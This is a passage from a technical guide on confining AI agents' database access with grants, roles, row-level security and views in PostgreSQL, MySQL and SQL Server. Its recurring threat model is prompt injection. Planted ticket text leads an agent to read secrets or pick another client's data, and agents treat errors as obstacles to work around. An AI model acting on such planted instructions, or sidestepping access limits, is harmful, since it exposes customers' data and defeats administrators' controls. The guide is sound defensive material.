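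An administrator can make read-only the default for a whole session, for a database or in the server's configuration file, but an agent that writes free-form SQL can override it. According to the same manual page, the setting for an individual transaction overrides the session's default, and a client can choose that setting with ordinary SQL. postgresqlco.nf's *default_transaction_read_only*, an entry in an unofficial guide to PostgreSQL's settings, therefore calls the default "not really a security setting" and recommends it mainly against accidental changes.

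It has some value for that purpose, because an agent that misreads a request and tries to update a row would receive an error. But an agent can treat an error as an obstacle to work around, as the deletions described earlier showed, and here it could do so by running a statement that the account is allowed to run.

An account without write grants cannot gain write access by changing a session setting, because the database checks the account's grants for every statement. The account must also own none of the tables and belong to no role that can write to them, since either would give it write access. A function that runs with its owner's rights could also write on the account's behalf. Supabase's read-only mode limits writes through the account's grants.

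### What a replica adds

A replica is a server that continuously copies changes from the main one, called the primary, and can answer queries while doing so. PostgreSQL's *Hot Standby* describes every connection to such a server as strictly read-only, so clients can't write even to temporary tables. The setting that makes transactions read-only is always on, and a client that tries to turn it off gets an error.

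A replica blocks writes only until it takes over from a failed primary, which may happen without warning. Existing sessions stay connected and can then start transactions that write, so the agent account must not have write grants even if it only ever connects to a replica. According to the manual, a read-only replica also doesn't prevent writes to other databases through dblink, a module for querying remote databases, or operations that functions carry out outside the database.

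A replica doesn't limit what an account can read. It holds the same tables as the primary, and administrators can change grants only on the primary. If the support desk's agent account can read `integration_tokens` on the primary, it can also read that table on the replica.

The replica does help with expensive queries, because they run on a different machine from the one that takes orders and saves tickets. But a long query can still delay incoming changes on the replica, which makes its data older for everyone else who reads it, or PostgreSQL can cancel the query once a time limit passes. An administrator can reduce these cancellations with the `hot_standby_feedback` setting, but the primary then has to keep outdated row versions for longer, so its tables may grow.

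Even in normal operation, a replica lags slightly behind the primary, so an agent that reads from it may tell an employee that a ticket doesn't exist when it arrived a moment ago. This matters little for an agent that produces weekly reports, but more for one that answers people waiting at a support desk.

### When the database refuses a sensible question

Fei and colleagues also want the database to enforce access rules, but they give an example of a problem this leaves unsolved. A sales analyst asks which departments have the highest average sales revenue per employee, and the model writes a correct query that joins the sales table to the employee table. The database refuses the query because the analyst's role may read sales but not each employee's department. The data are safe, but the analyst has no answer and cannot tell from the refusal whether a permitted query would have come close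 to answering the question, or whether the model should have declined at the start.

Ideally, the model would explain that the role doesn't include departments, and perhaps offer a breakdown that it does include. But it might keep rewriting the query instead, since clients usually pass errors back to the model for another try. Each attempt fails safely, but the failures add up in the log, where administrators may be looking for signs of an attack. GPT-5-mini used a forbidden column in about 69 of 1,534 honest questions. A database would have refused those queries, making an attacker's failed attempts harder to pick out.

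The database also can't detect a query that uses only permitted columns but answers a different question from the one the employee asked, so the employee receives a plausible wrong figure. Only the model, or a person who reads the SQL, can catch this. It was the more common failure for GPT-5-mini, and hiding the forbidden columns doubled its frequency. If the column names aren't secret, a stronger model may therefore do better with a prompt that lists the forbidden columns and marks them as forbidden, while the database still denies access to their contents. The weaker models in the same test showed the opposite pattern, so it is worth trying both prompts on the model that will be used.

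## Accounts, roles and grants in the three systems

The database will refuse a query on `integration_tokens` only if the agent account has no right to read that table from any source. Besides direct grants, an account may hold rights through a role, through ownership, or through defaults that apply to every account. PostgreSQL, MySQL and SQL Server use different rules to combine these into the account's effective privileges. If the support desk creates an account called `support_agent` and grants it nothing, what the account can do still depends on the system, as does its access to a sixth table that a developer adds next month.

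The rules below apply to PostgreSQL 19, MySQL 9.7 and SQL Server 2025. PostgreSQL 19 is the latest version of PostgreSQL and was announced on 19 November (PostgreSQL, 2026). Most rules also hold in older versions, with one important exception in PostgreSQL's `public` schema.

### PostgreSQL adds rights and never subtracts them

To run the query about ticket 4812, `support_agent` needs CONNECT on the database, and the server's connection file, `pg_hba.conf`, must allow the connection. It also needs USAGE on the schema that holds the tables, which lets it look up objects there, and SELECT on `tickets` and `orders`, or at least on every column the query mentions.

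According to PostgreSQL's *GRANT*, a role's rights are the sum of its direct grants, the grants to roles it belongs to, and the grants to PUBLIC. PUBLIC is a built-in group of all roles, including those created later. PostgreSQL has no command for denying a right, and REVOKE only removes a grant that exists. If a developer once granted SELECT on `orders` to PUBLIC, `support_agent` can still read the table after an administrator revokes SELECT from that role. The administrator has to find and revoke the grant to PUBLIC.

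The right to drop a table or alter its definition belongs to the table's owner and cannot be granted or revoked separately. Owners can revoke their own right to write to a table, but PostgreSQL always lets them grant it back to themselves. The login that developers use to change the database's structure usually owns the tables, so an agent using that login can drop them regardless of the grants.

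PostgreSQL's *Role Membership* describes two ways a member can use a role's rights. With the INHERIT option, the member has those rights all the time. With the SET option, the member can switch to the role during a session, and then has the role's rights in place of its own. Powerful attributes such as SUPERUSER are never inherited, but a member can use them after switching to a role that has them.

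Suppose the support desk makes `support_agent` a member of `desk_admin` without INHERIT, so that the account has no administrative rights until it switches roles. This is reasonable for a person, who has to switch deliberately and so is less likely to delete something by accident. It does little to restrain an agent that writes free-form SQL, because the agent can switch roles with one ordinary statement unless the administrator has turned off the SET option, which is on by default. An assessment of the agent account's effective privileges should therefore include every role it can switch to.

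The PostgreSQL documentation warns that a member with SET off and INHERIT on may still gain full access to the role by altering objects the role owns, and advises that the role own none. The simplest safe arrangement is a single group role for agents that has no special attributes and owns no objects, and to which the administrator grants only the privileges the task requires.

### What a new PostgreSQL role can already do

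With no grants at all, `support_agent` cannot read any row of the five tables. PostgreSQL gives PUBLIC no rights on new tables, columns or schemas. But it does give PUBLIC some rights on other kinds of object, and the new role gets them immediately:

- CONNECT on every database on the server, unless someone has revoked it. If the same server holds a payroll database, the agent account can log in there as well, though it can't read the tables.
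- TEMPORARY, which allows it to create temporary tables.
- EXECUTE on functions and procedures, including those that the company's own developers write.
- USAGE on data types and on procedural languages, in which people write functions.

According to the PostgreSQL documentation, a role without USAGE on a schema can still see the names of the objects in it by querying the system catalogs, the tables in which PostgreSQL describes its own contents. These catalogs also include column names. An agent that has never had access to `integration_tokens` can therefore learn that the table exists, so administrators shouldn't put anything confidential in a table's name.

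EXECUTE deserves the most attention. A function that runs with its owner's rights can read tables that the caller can't, and PostgreSQL lets every role call a new function by default. The manual advises revoking EXECUTE from PUBLIC in the same transaction that creates the function, so that nobody can call it in between. An administrator can also change the default for all functions that a given role creates:

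```sql
ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES FOR ROLE migrator
  REVOKE EXECUTE ON FUNCTIONS FROM PUBLIC;
```

Here `migrator` is the role that developers use to change the database's structure. Adding `IN SCHEMA public` to this command makes it useless. PostgreSQL's *ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES* explains that a setting for one schema can only add to the global setting, so it can't take away a right that PUBLIC has globally.

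### The `public` schema before and after version 15

If the support desk's developers never named a schema, all five tables are in the schema `public`, which exists in every new database and is unrelated to the group PUBLIC. Every role has USAGE on this schema by default, so only the lack of grants on the tables themselves keeps `support_agent` from accessing them.

Before PostgreSQL 15, every role could also create objects in the `public` schema. Most queries name a table without its schema, so PostgreSQL looks for the table in a list of schemas called the search path, which normally includes `public`. PostgreSQL's *Schemas* warns that a malicious user who can create objects in a schema on someone's search path can take control of that person's queries. An agent account with this right could therefore affect an administrator's session, even with no grant on any table.

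Version 15 removed the right for new databases, but upgrades keep whatever was there before. Misch, in *Revoke PUBLIC CREATE from public schema, now owned by pg_database_owner*, the message that accompanied the change, noted that the documentation had recommended the stricter setting since a 2018 vulnerability. He suggested that anyone who had declined the advice should look at it again. An administrator can't rely on the version number here. A database that began on version 13 and now runs on version 19 still allows every role to create objects in `public`, unless somebody has run the command that the manual gives:

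```sql
REVOKE CREATE ON SCHEMA public FROM PUBLIC;
```

### MySQL's accounts and levels of grant

MySQL identifies an account by its user name and host, so `'support_agent'@'10.0.0.5'` and `'support_agent'@'%'` are different accounts, which can have different passwords and grants. The percent sign matches any host. If both accounts match a connection, the server uses the one with the more specific host. An administrator who restricts one account can easily forget the other.

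The host part can limit an agent's account to the tool server's address, so that a password left in a file does not work from another machine. This restriction would not stop a coding agent running on the same machine as the tool server.

Each grant applies at one of five levels:

| Level | Written in a grant as | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Global | `*.*` | Every database on the server |
| Database | `support.*` | Everything in one database |
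| Table | `support.tickets` | One table |
| Column | `SELECT (name) ON support.customers` | The named columns |
| Routine | `PROCEDURE support.close_ticket` | One procedure or function |

The server stores these grants in separate system tables, and according to MySQL, the right that a request needs can come from any of them. If `support_agent` has SELECT on `support.*`, it can read `integration_tokens`, and the administrator can't exclude that table because there is no table-level grant to revoke. The administrator can instead grant SELECT on the other four tables by name or move the secrets to a different database.

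MySQL treats an underscore in a grant's database name as a wildcard for any single character, so a grant on `support_desk.*` also covers a database called `support2desk`. A backslash before the underscore prevents this. MySQL deprecated wildcards in database grants in version 8.2 and may remove them.

MySQL tables have no owner, so an account that creates a table needs grants to use it, like any other account. Grants on a table also remain after somebody drops it. If the support desk drops `ticket_export` and a developer later creates a table of that name with different contents, the old grants apply to the new table.

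### MySQL's roles and partial revokes

A MySQL role has no effect until it is active in the session, so a new account can still get "access denied" after an administrator grants it a role. The administrator can make it a default role for the account or turn on the server setting `activate_all_roles_on_login`, which is off by default. Otherwise the account has to activate the role in each session.

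As with PostgreSQL's SET option, an agent that writes its own SQL can activate any role granted to its account, so an administrator should count inactive roles as part of the account's access. `SHOW GRANTS` lists an account's roles by name, but it shows the privileges inside them only when the administrator adds a USING clause that names the roles.

Partial revokes are the closest MySQL comes to an explicit denial. MySQL's *Privilege Restriction Using Partial Revokes* describes them as a way to revoke a global privilege for particular databases while keeping it for the rest. The administrator must first enable the `partial_revokes` setting. An account could then have SELECT on `*.*` except for a database called `payroll`.

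MySQL's partial revokes don't work on individual tables, so they can't protect `integration_tokens` inside the `support` database. They also disappear if somebody later grants the account the same privilege on the excluded database. They are mainly useful for accounts that need global access. An agent account rarely does, and a short list of table grants is easier to check than a global grant with exceptions.

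A new MySQL account can do less than a new PostgreSQL role. It can log in from a matching host and run a query that uses no tables. It can't create temporary tables or call the company's functions, and lists of databases and tables show it only those on which it has privileges. MySQL has no equivalent of PUBLIC, but an administrator can name mandatory roles that every account then has. No mandatory roles are set by default.

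### SQL Server's logins, users and containers

In SQL Server, a login lets a client connect to the server, and a database user, normally linked to a login, holds rights inside one database. A login with no user in the support desk's database can't access it unless an administrator has enabled the built-in `guest` user there.

Microsoft's documentation calls anything that can carry a permission a securable. Securables are nested. A server contains databases, a database contains schemas, and a schema contains tables, views and procedures. A permission on a container applies to its contents, so SELECT on a schema gives SELECT on every table in it, including tables added later.

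A new login can see the names of the server's databases and create temporary tables. Once the administrator adds a user for it in the support desk's database, `support_agent` can connect there but can't read any of the five tables or run the company's procedures. It can't see the tables' names either, because SQL Server hides an object's description from users who have no permission on it. Every user belongs to a role called `public`, which works much like PostgreSQL's PUBLIC, so a careless grant to that role also applies to the agent.

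SQL Server's fixed roles come with set permissions. For example, `db_datareader` can read every user-created table and view in the database, and `db_owner` has full control of the database. A user has the permissions of all its database roles from the start of the session, without having to activate them.

### GRANT, DENY and REVOKE

SQL Server is the only one of the three systems with a general command for refusing a right. GRANT gives a permission, DENY forbids it, and REVOKE removes an existing GRANT or DENY. When it checks a statement, SQL Server collects every GRANT and DENY on the object and its containers for the login, the database user and all their roles. A single DENY overrides every GRANT. SQL Server skips the check for administrators of the whole server and for the database's `dbo` user.

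Suppose `support_agent` belongs to `db_datareader`. In PostgreSQL or MySQL, an administrator who wanted to exclude one table from such broad access would have to replace it with narrower grants. In SQL Server one more statement is enough:

```sql
DENY SELECT ON dbo.integration_tokens TO agent_limits;
```

Here the role `agent_limits` contains `support_agent`. Denying the permission to the role is safer than denying it to the user directly, because a later GRANT of SELECT on the table to the user would replace the user's own DENY on that table but not the role's.

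A DENY on a table doesn't apply to the table's owner or the server's administrators. It also doesn't apply when a user reads the table through a view or procedure that has the same owner as the table, because SQL Server then doesn't check permissions on the table.

There is also an exception for columns. If `agent_limits` has a DENY on the whole of `integration_tokens` and somebody grants `support_agent` SELECT on one of its columns, the agent can read that column. Microsoft describes this as an inconsistency that it keeps for backward compatibility. A review therefore has to list column grants as well as table-level DENYs. A server option for Common Criteria compliance, a security certification, makes the table-level DENY take precedence. It also changes other behaviour across the whole server and can slow it down, so removing the column grant is usually better.

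### Grants on single columns

All three systems can limit an account to certain columns of a table. If the support desk's agent needs customers' names and companies but not their email addresses, the administrator can write this in any of them, apart from small differences in how each names the account and the table:

```sql
GRANT SELECT (customer_id, name, company) ON customers TO support_agent;
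```

Granting access to the whole table and then revoking it on `email` doesn't work in PostgreSQL, because a column-level revoke doesn't affect the table-level grant. MySQL also adds together the privileges granted at each level, so a table-level grant covers every column. In SQL Server, a DENY on the `email` column overrides a GRANT on the table.

A grant on the whole table also covers any column that developers add later, such as a phone number or a password reset code. Column grants avoid this because they cover only the listed columns.

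The main disadvantage of column-level grants is that `SELECT *`, which selects every column, fails if the account lacks access to any of them. Language models often write it when they explore an unfamiliar table. The agent may waste several attempts this way, though listing the permitted columns in the prompt should prevent most of these failures.

PostgreSQL and MySQL can also restrict INSERT to certain columns, which SQL Server can't. PostgreSQL fills any columns left out with their default values. Suppose `ticket_replies` has a column `published` that is false by default, and the web page shows only published replies. An agent with INSERT on only the ticket number and text columns could draft a reply but couldn't publish it. If the table numbers its rows with a sequence (a counter that PostgreSQL stores as a separate object), the account may need a separate grant on the sequence.

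### Roles that can read everything

Administrators often give a new reporting tool a role that can read all the data. PostgreSQL has offered `pg_read_all_data` for this since version 14, and SQL Server has `db_datareader`. MySQL has no built-in role of this kind, so administrators grant SELECT on a database or on `*.*`.

`pg_read_all_data` grants wider access than its SQL Server counterpart. PostgreSQL's *Predefined Roles* describes it as equivalent to SELECT on all tables, views and sequences and USAGE on all schemas. Because roles belong to the whole server and PUBLIC has CONNECT on each database by default, a member can read every database on the server unless something else blocks access. Members are still subject to row-level security. The manual mentions that an administrator may wish to exempt them from it, which makes sense for backups but would give an agent the same exemption that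 left the Supabase demonstration's secrets unprotected.

The role can also gain permissions in a new version. The manual warns that the permissions of predefined roles may change and tells administrators to watch the release notes. According to the version 19 notes (PostgreSQL, 2026), `pg_read_all_data` can now read large objects, which are files and other bulky data that PostgreSQL stores outside ordinary tables. The change helps users who aren't superusers make backups, but an agent account that already belonged to the role gains access to large objects on upgrade, without a new grant.

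In MySQL, SELECT on `*.*` includes the `mysql` database, which holds the accounts and their password hashes. MySQL's security guidelines tell administrators to give only root accounts access to its `user` table. Granting SELECT only on the databases the task needs avoids the problem.

The case for giving a human analyst such a role is fairly good. Analysts can't predict which tables next week's question will involve, and waiting for an administrator to grant access to each one wastes their time. They are also answerable to their employer, and would not follow an instruction they found in a support ticket to copy out passwords.

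The questions people ask an agent are just as hard to predict, so broad read access is still convenient. The rest of the argument for it doesn't apply, because a ticket can mislead the agent. Broad read access also increases the number of places where an instruction could be hidden. An agent that can read only `orders` never sees text from outsiders, but one with a read-everything role can also read `tickets` and any other table that outsiders can fill.

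With narrower grants, somebody has to review refused queries and decide whether to add a table to the grant. This should be manageable for the support desk, because nearly all its questions concern the same four tables. A company whose agent answers questions across several hundred tables would find it much harder, and might do better to group the tables into schemas by sensitivity and grant access by schema.

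### Tables that arrive after the grants

An account usually gains unintended access after setup, when the database changes but the grants stay the same. Suppose a support desk set up its agent in January, when the database had four tables and none held secrets. The administrator gave the agent's account a role that could read every table, including any added later, which seemed harmless. In March a developer connected the product to the clients' other systems and created `integration_tokens` to store the passwords. The agent could read them immediately, although nobody had changed a grant.

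The agent gains access to the new table automatically if it has `pg_read_all_data` in PostgreSQL, a global or database-level grant in MySQL, or `db_datareader` or a schema-level or database-level grant in SQL Server. If the administrator had granted access to the four tables by name, the agent would not have had access to the new one in any of the three systems.

In PostgreSQL, `GRANT SELECT ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA public` covers only the tables that exist when it runs, so it doesn't let the agent read tables added later. This is safe, but inconvenient when the agent needs a new table. Administrators who tire of the resulting errors may grant the `pg_read_all_data` role instead, or set default privileges for future tables.

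Default privileges depend on who creates the table. CYBERTEC, a PostgreSQL consultancy, calls the FOR ROLE clause a frequent cause of confusion. If the administrator omits it, the setting applies only to tables that the administrator creates. When a table is created, PostgreSQL applies only the current role's defaults, not those of any role it belongs to. The agent may therefore have access to a table that the `migrator` role creates but not to one that a developer creates by hand, or the reverse.

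A safer use of the feature is to reserve one schema for data that the agent may read:

```sql
ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES FOR ROLE migrator IN SCHEMA agent_readable
  GRANT SELECT ON TABLES TO support_agent;
```

A developer then gives the agent access to a table by putting it in that schema, and tables elsewhere remain inaccessible to the agent. SQL Server allows the same arrangement with a grant on the schema. In MySQL, where a schema and a database are the same thing, the developer uses a separate database.

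Even so, somebody will eventually put a table in the wrong place. The best protection is to check what the account can actually read after each change to the database's structure. In PostgreSQL, an administrator can run this query:

```sql
SELECT schemaname, tablename
FROM pg_tables
WHERE schemaname NOT IN ('pg_catalog', 'information_schema')
  AND has_any_column_privilege(
        'support_agent',
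        format('%I.%I', schemaname, tablename),
        'SELECT');
```

The list includes every table where the account can read at least one column, whether through a direct grant, an inherited role or PUBLIC. It leaves out views, and tables that the account could read only after switching to another role. In SQL Server, `HAS_PERMS_BY_NAME` reports the current user's effective permissions, so an administrator can impersonate the agent's user and test each table. If an unexpected table appears in the list, somebody can remove the account's access before the agent reads the table while working on a ticket.

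The table below compares the three systems' rules for an agent account.

| | PostgreSQL 19 | MySQL 9.7 | SQL Server 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New account with no grants | Connects to any database by default, sees table names, creates temporary tables, calls functions in `public`; reads no user tables | Connects from matching hosts; sees and reads no user tables | Login sees database names and creates temporary tables; a database user sees and reads no user tables |
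| Explicit denial | None | Partial revokes only, which exclude whole databases from a global grant | DENY, which overrides grants except a column-level GRANT under a table-level DENY |
| Finest grain of a grant | Column, for SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE and REFERENCES | Column, for the same four | Column, for SELECT, UPDATE and REFERENCES |
| Role activation | Automatic with INHERIT; otherwise the session can switch to the role if SET is on | Inactive until the session activates the role or an administrator makes it a default | Always active |
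| Tables added later | Closed, unless default privileges or `pg_read_all_data` cover them | Open under a database-level or global grant; closed under table grants, unless an old grant has the same table name | Open under a schema-level or database-level grant or `db_datareader`; closed under table grants |

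## Limiting an account to certain rows and columns

A grant on a table covers every row in it. If the support desk's agent can read `customers`, it can read the records of all 40,000 people, and column grants only limit which fields it sees in each record. If a ticket comes from someone at Harbour, an invented client company with 200 people in the table, the agent needs at most those 200 rows, or 0.5% of the total. An administrator can enforce that limit with a view, which the account reads in place of the table, or with row-level security, which attaches a filter to the table itself.

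### Row-level security in PostgreSQL

In PostgreSQL, the table's owner sets up row-level security with two commands. Here the agent logs in as `agent_harbour`, an account that serves only this company:

```sql
ALTER TABLE customers ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY harbour_only ON customers TO agent_harbour
  USING (company = 'Harbour');
```

PostgreSQL evaluates the USING condition for each row and skips any row for which it isn't true. The account still needs a grant on the table, because a policy only narrows what the grants allow. If the account has SELECT, the agent can read only 200 customers, however the model words its query. If it also has UPDATE, a statement without a WHERE clause changes at most 200 rows.

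The first command also affects other accounts. Once row security is on, PostgreSQL denies access to every row by default, according to its *Row Security Policies*. The `customers` table would appear empty on the support desk's website until somebody wrote a policy for the website's login, unless that login owns the table. People notice this mistake quickly, unlike an excessive grant, which can go unnoticed for years.

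A policy can also have a WITH CHECK condition, which tests new rows and the new versions of updated rows, while USING tests existing rows. If a policy has only USING, PostgreSQL uses that condition for both tests, so `agent_harbour` can't add a customer to another company or move one there. With separate conditions, an UPDATE policy on `tickets` could require the status "open" in USING and allow only "open" or "waiting" in WITH CHECK, so the agent could put an open ticket on hold but not close it.

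PostgreSQL raises an error for a row that fails WITH CHECK but silently skips a row that fails USING. An update aimed at another company's customer therefore succeeds without changing anything, and the agent may report that it made the change. If an employee asks how many customers the support desk has, the agent will count only the rows it can see and answer 200. These mistakes don't leak data, but they mislead the employee. It helps to tell the model in its prompt that it sees only one company's rows, and to have the tool server report how many rows each statement changed.

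By default, policies are permissive, and PostgreSQL combines them with OR. A policy that a developer adds for another purpose can therefore widen the agent's access. If someone lets all accounts see customers on trial subscriptions, `agent_harbour` will see Harbour's people and everyone on a trial. Restrictive policies prevent this because PostgreSQL combines them with AND:

```sql
CREATE POLICY harbour_cap ON customers AS RESTRICTIVE TO agent_harbour
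  USING (company = 'Harbour');
```

A restrictive policy doesn't give access to anything by itself, so the account needs the permissive one as well.

### Exemptions and gaps in PostgreSQL's policies

Superusers and roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute always skip the policies. A table's owner also skips them unless the table has FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY set. Only the owner can add policies or turn row security on and off, so an agent that logs in as the owner could remove its own limits. The agent account should have none of these exemptions.

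Policies don't apply to TRUNCATE, which empties a whole table, so the agent account shouldn't have that privilege either. They also don't apply to checks on unique values and foreign keys. Suppose `customers` allows each email address only once. An account that can insert Harbour customers will get an error if it tries an address that belongs to someone at another company, which reveals that the address is in the table. To prevent this, the support desk can require the combination of company and address to be unique, instead of the address alone, or withhold INSERT from the account.

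The PostgreSQL manual recommends policy conditions that use only values in the row itself, because a condition that consults another table can read outdated data from it. In the manual's example, an administrator lowers a user's clearance and, in the same transaction, puts new secret text in a row that the user could previously read. If the user's query is already waiting to lock that row, PostgreSQL may check the old clearance and return the new text. The administrator can prevent this by changing the clearance first and waiting for all running transactions to end before adding the secret. The risk is small for the support desk, since customers rarely change companies.

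Two recent PostgreSQL bugs weakened policies even on correctly configured databases. *CVE-2026-14666* describes a bug, fixed in August 2026, that let a session keep using cached policies after a change to an account's roles required different ones. In November, PostgreSQL (2026) fixed a flaw that let an account remove restrictive policies from tables it didn't own. That update was the last for version 14, so anyone who relies on row-level security in that version should move to a newer one.

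### PostgreSQL views and whose rights they use

A view can select both rows and columns:

```sql
CREATE VIEW harbour_customers WITH (security_barrier) AS
  SELECT customer_id, name, company
  FROM customers
  WHERE company = 'Harbour';

GRANT SELECT ON harbour_customers TO agent_harbour;
```

By default, the view reads `customers` with the view owner's rights, so the account needs no grant on that table. The view leaves out the email column. `SELECT *` works on the view but would fail on the table if the account had grants only on the other columns. Columns added to the table later don't appear in the view.

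Without the `security_barrier` option, a view can hide columns but can't reliably hide rows, because PostgreSQL may evaluate the conditions in a user's query before those in the view if that is faster. According to PostgreSQL's *Rules and Privileges*, a function in the user's query can then receive values from hidden rows and disclose them, for example in an error message. With the option, PostgreSQL applies the view's filter first, except that it may run functions marked as leakproof earlier. Row-level security policies have this protection automatically.

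The option is off by default because it rules out some fast ways of running a query. The slowdown may be small here because many equality operators are leakproof, so an agent's search for one customer number can still use an index.

Even with `security_barrier`, someone who writes queries can use query plans and running times to infer a little about hidden rows, such as roughly how many there are. PostgreSQL's advice is that granting any access to the data is probably unwise if such inferences are a concern. The support desk should follow this advice for `integration_tokens` and give the agent no view of it, however narrow.

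A view can expose rows that row-level security would otherwise hide. PostgreSQL's *CREATE VIEW* explains that, by default, the policies of the view's owner apply. If the owner of `customers` creates a view of the whole table, `agent_harbour` can see all 40,000 people through it, because the table's owner is exempt from the policies. With the `security_invoker` option, available since version 15, PostgreSQL applies the caller's permissions and policies instead, so the caller needs its own grants on the table.

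The simplest design uses one of two arrangements throughout. In the first, the account has no table grants and reads only views that contain their own filters. In the second, the account has table grants with row-level security policies, and every view it can read uses `security_invoker`.

Accounts with the right grants can also write through simple views. The view's filter limits which rows they can change, but an update can move a row out of the view, and an insert can create one outside it. Adding `WITH CHECK OPTION` to the view prevents both. Until November 2026, an upsert, which inserts a row or updates an existing one, could also change rows that the view should hide. The manual had documented this behaviour, but PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* (2026) list it as a vulnerability and describe the fix. An agent that only reads customers should have only SELECT on the view, which avoids these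 problems.

### Security policies in SQL Server

In SQL Server, the administrator puts the condition in a function and attaches it to the table with a security policy:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION rls.company_rows (@company AS nvarchar(50))
RETURNS TABLE
WITH SCHEMABINDING
AS RETURN
  SELECT 1 AS allowed
  WHERE (USER_NAME() = N'agent_harbour' AND @company = N'Harbour')
     OR USER_NAME() = N'desk_website';
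GO

CREATE SECURITY POLICY rls.one_company
  ADD FILTER PREDICATE rls.company_rows(company) ON dbo.customers,
  ADD BLOCK PREDICATE rls.company_rows(company) ON dbo.customers AFTER INSERT,
  ADD BLOCK PREDICATE rls.company_rows(company) ON dbo.customers AFTER UPDATE
  WITH (STATE = ON);
```

SQL Server calls the policy's function for each row and allows access to the row if the function returns a result. The filter predicate silently hides other rows from SELECT, UPDATE and DELETE. It doesn't stop an account from inserting a customer at another company or moving one there, so the policy also needs block predicates, which reject such changes with an error. PostgreSQL covers both cases with a single USING condition, so an administrator used to PostgreSQL could easily forget the block predicates.

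According to Microsoft's *Row-level security*, a policy also applies to the table's owner and to the database's `dbo` user. The function above therefore has to name the website's account, and administrators who need to see every row must add themselves too. Administrators can alter or drop the policy, but auditing can record these changes.

A policy on `customers` doesn't cover every copy of its data. If the table keeps a history of old row versions, the history table needs its own predicates. Change Data Capture, which records changes to a table, can expose entire hidden rows to members of the role that controls access to the change data. An agent account should not belong to that role.

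Microsoft also describes side channels that remain when a policy works as intended. For example, someone can write a query that fails only if a hidden value equals a particular guess, so an error confirms the guess. Predicate functions should also not depend on session options, such as the date format, because people who can run arbitrary queries can change them. An agent that writes free-form SQL can exploit these weaknesses if it follows a planted instruction to do so. The tool server can replace detailed error messages with general ones, but these still reveal to the model whether a query failed.

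### Why masking doesn't keep a value secret

Dynamic data masking, which SQL Server has offered since 2016, changes how a column's values appear in results. An administrator might mask `email` so that accounts without the UNMASK permission see only the first letter of an address followed by Xs. Masking doesn't hide any rows or change the stored values.

When a column mask applies only to a query's output, the conditions in the query still compare the real values. If a payroll table masks salaries, a user can ask which employees earn between two amounts and narrow the range until they know a salary almost exactly. This takes a person some patience, but an agent can run dozens of such queries within one task.

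Masking still helps prevent accidental disclosure, because a model that receives masked addresses from an ordinary query can't repeat the real ones to a customer. To keep a column secret from an account that writes its own queries, the administrator should deny access to the column or provide a view without it. InfoQ's *MySQL 9.7* (2026) lists dynamic data masking among that version's new security features. Before relying on it, administrators should test whether conditions on a masked column compare the real values in MySQL too.

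### MySQL's substitute for row-level security

MySQL still has no built-in row-level security, as AWS noted in 2025 and the documentation of Appwrite, a platform for hosting applications, confirms in 2026. The usual substitute is a view filtered by account:

```sql
CREATE SQL SECURITY DEFINER VIEW my_customers AS
  SELECT c.customer_id, c.name, c.company
  FROM customers AS c
  JOIN agent_companies AS a ON a.company = c.company
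  WHERE a.account = SUBSTRING_INDEX(USER(), '@', 1);
```

The `agent_companies` table records which company each account serves. The view reads both tables with its definer's rights, so the agent's account needs only SELECT on the view.

The filter has to use `USER()` because, according to MySQL's documentation, `CURRENT_USER()` in such a view returns the definer's account. Filtering on it would give every caller the same rows. In PostgreSQL, `CURRENT_USER` in a view always returns the caller, so developers shouldn't copy a view from one system to the other unchanged. `USER()` returns the name the client gave at login, so it is unsuitable on a server with anonymous accounts, which accept any name.

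AWS's version of the substitute adds a column to each table for the authorised user's name, and uses both views and triggers (code that runs automatically when rows change).

In PostgreSQL and SQL Server the policy belongs to the table, so it filters the rows even if the account later receives broader grants. A MySQL view restricts an account only if the account has no other access to the data, such as a grant on `support.*`. MySQL also has no equivalent of `security_barrier`, so the view gives weaker protection against queries designed to reveal hidden rows.

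### Telling the database whom the agent is acting for

The PostgreSQL and SQL Server examples name one company, but the support desk serves 200, so the database must be given the right company for each session. When a support employee uses the agent, that company depends on who wrote the ticket, not on the employee, because employees help every company. If customers talked to the agent themselves, it would depend on the customer's login.

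| Method | Who supplies the identity | Can free-form SQL in the same session change it? |
|---|---|---|
| A login for each user or company | The tool server, by choosing the login | No, unless the account can switch to another role or user |
| A session variable | The application, after connecting | Yes |
| SQL Server's read-only session context | The application, after connecting | No, until the connection closes |
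| A view with a parameter | The application, with each query | No, provided that only the application can set the parameter |

Separate logins depend only on the database's own authentication and work in all three systems. However, someone has to create and remove the accounts and manage their passwords. Applications also often keep a pool of open connections for reuse, which is harder with hundreds of accounts.

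Session variables avoid this by letting everyone share one account. MikroORM's *Row Level Security*, the documentation of a library that connects programs to databases, describes the PostgreSQL version. For each request, the application stores the current client's identity in the session, and the policy reads it from there:

```sql
CREATE POLICY one_company ON customers TO support_agent
  USING (company = current_setting('app.company', true));
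```

If nobody has set a company, the condition matches no rows. This works well when developers have written every statement, because it protects customers if a query lacks a filter. But PostgreSQL lets any session change this kind of setting, so if the agent writes free-form SQL, its row limit must not depend on a value its own statements can set.

SQL Server meets this requirement with a read-only option. The policy's function compares the company with `SESSION_CONTEXT(N'company')`, and the tool server sets the value before it runs any statement from the model:

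```sql
EXEC sp_set_session_context
  @key = N'company', @value = N'Harbour', @read_only = 1;
```

According to Microsoft, nobody can then change the value until the connection closes or returns to the pool. The tool server must set every key that the policy reads and must not let tasks for different companies share a connection.

Google's AlloyDB, a managed database compatible with PostgreSQL, keeps the identity separate from the query. Google Cloud's *Parameterized secure views overview* describes views that contain a named parameter:

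```sql
CREATE VIEW company_customers WITH (security_barrier) AS
  SELECT customer_id, name, company
  FROM customers
  WHERE company = $@company;
```

The application gives AlloyDB the model's query and a value for the parameter, which AlloyDB uses throughout the query. A single database role with access to the view but not the table can serve all users. AlloyDB restricts what these queries can do because Google designed the feature partly for queries written by language models. Google also offers the feature in Cloud SQL, its managed service for PostgreSQL and MySQL (Google Cloud, *Overview of parameterized secure views in Cloud SQL*), but neither database system includes it.

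These views protect the data only if the model can't choose the parameter. If the tool server offered a tool with "query" and "company" as arguments, text in a ticket could lead the model to name a different company. Google's *alloydb-ai-nl Tool*, which documents one of its tool server's tools, strongly recommends filling the parameters from the user's authenticated identity or from fixed values that the model can't see. The same applies to the other methods, because choosing a login or filling a session context from the model's output would let the model control its own limit.

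### Confining the agent to one client company

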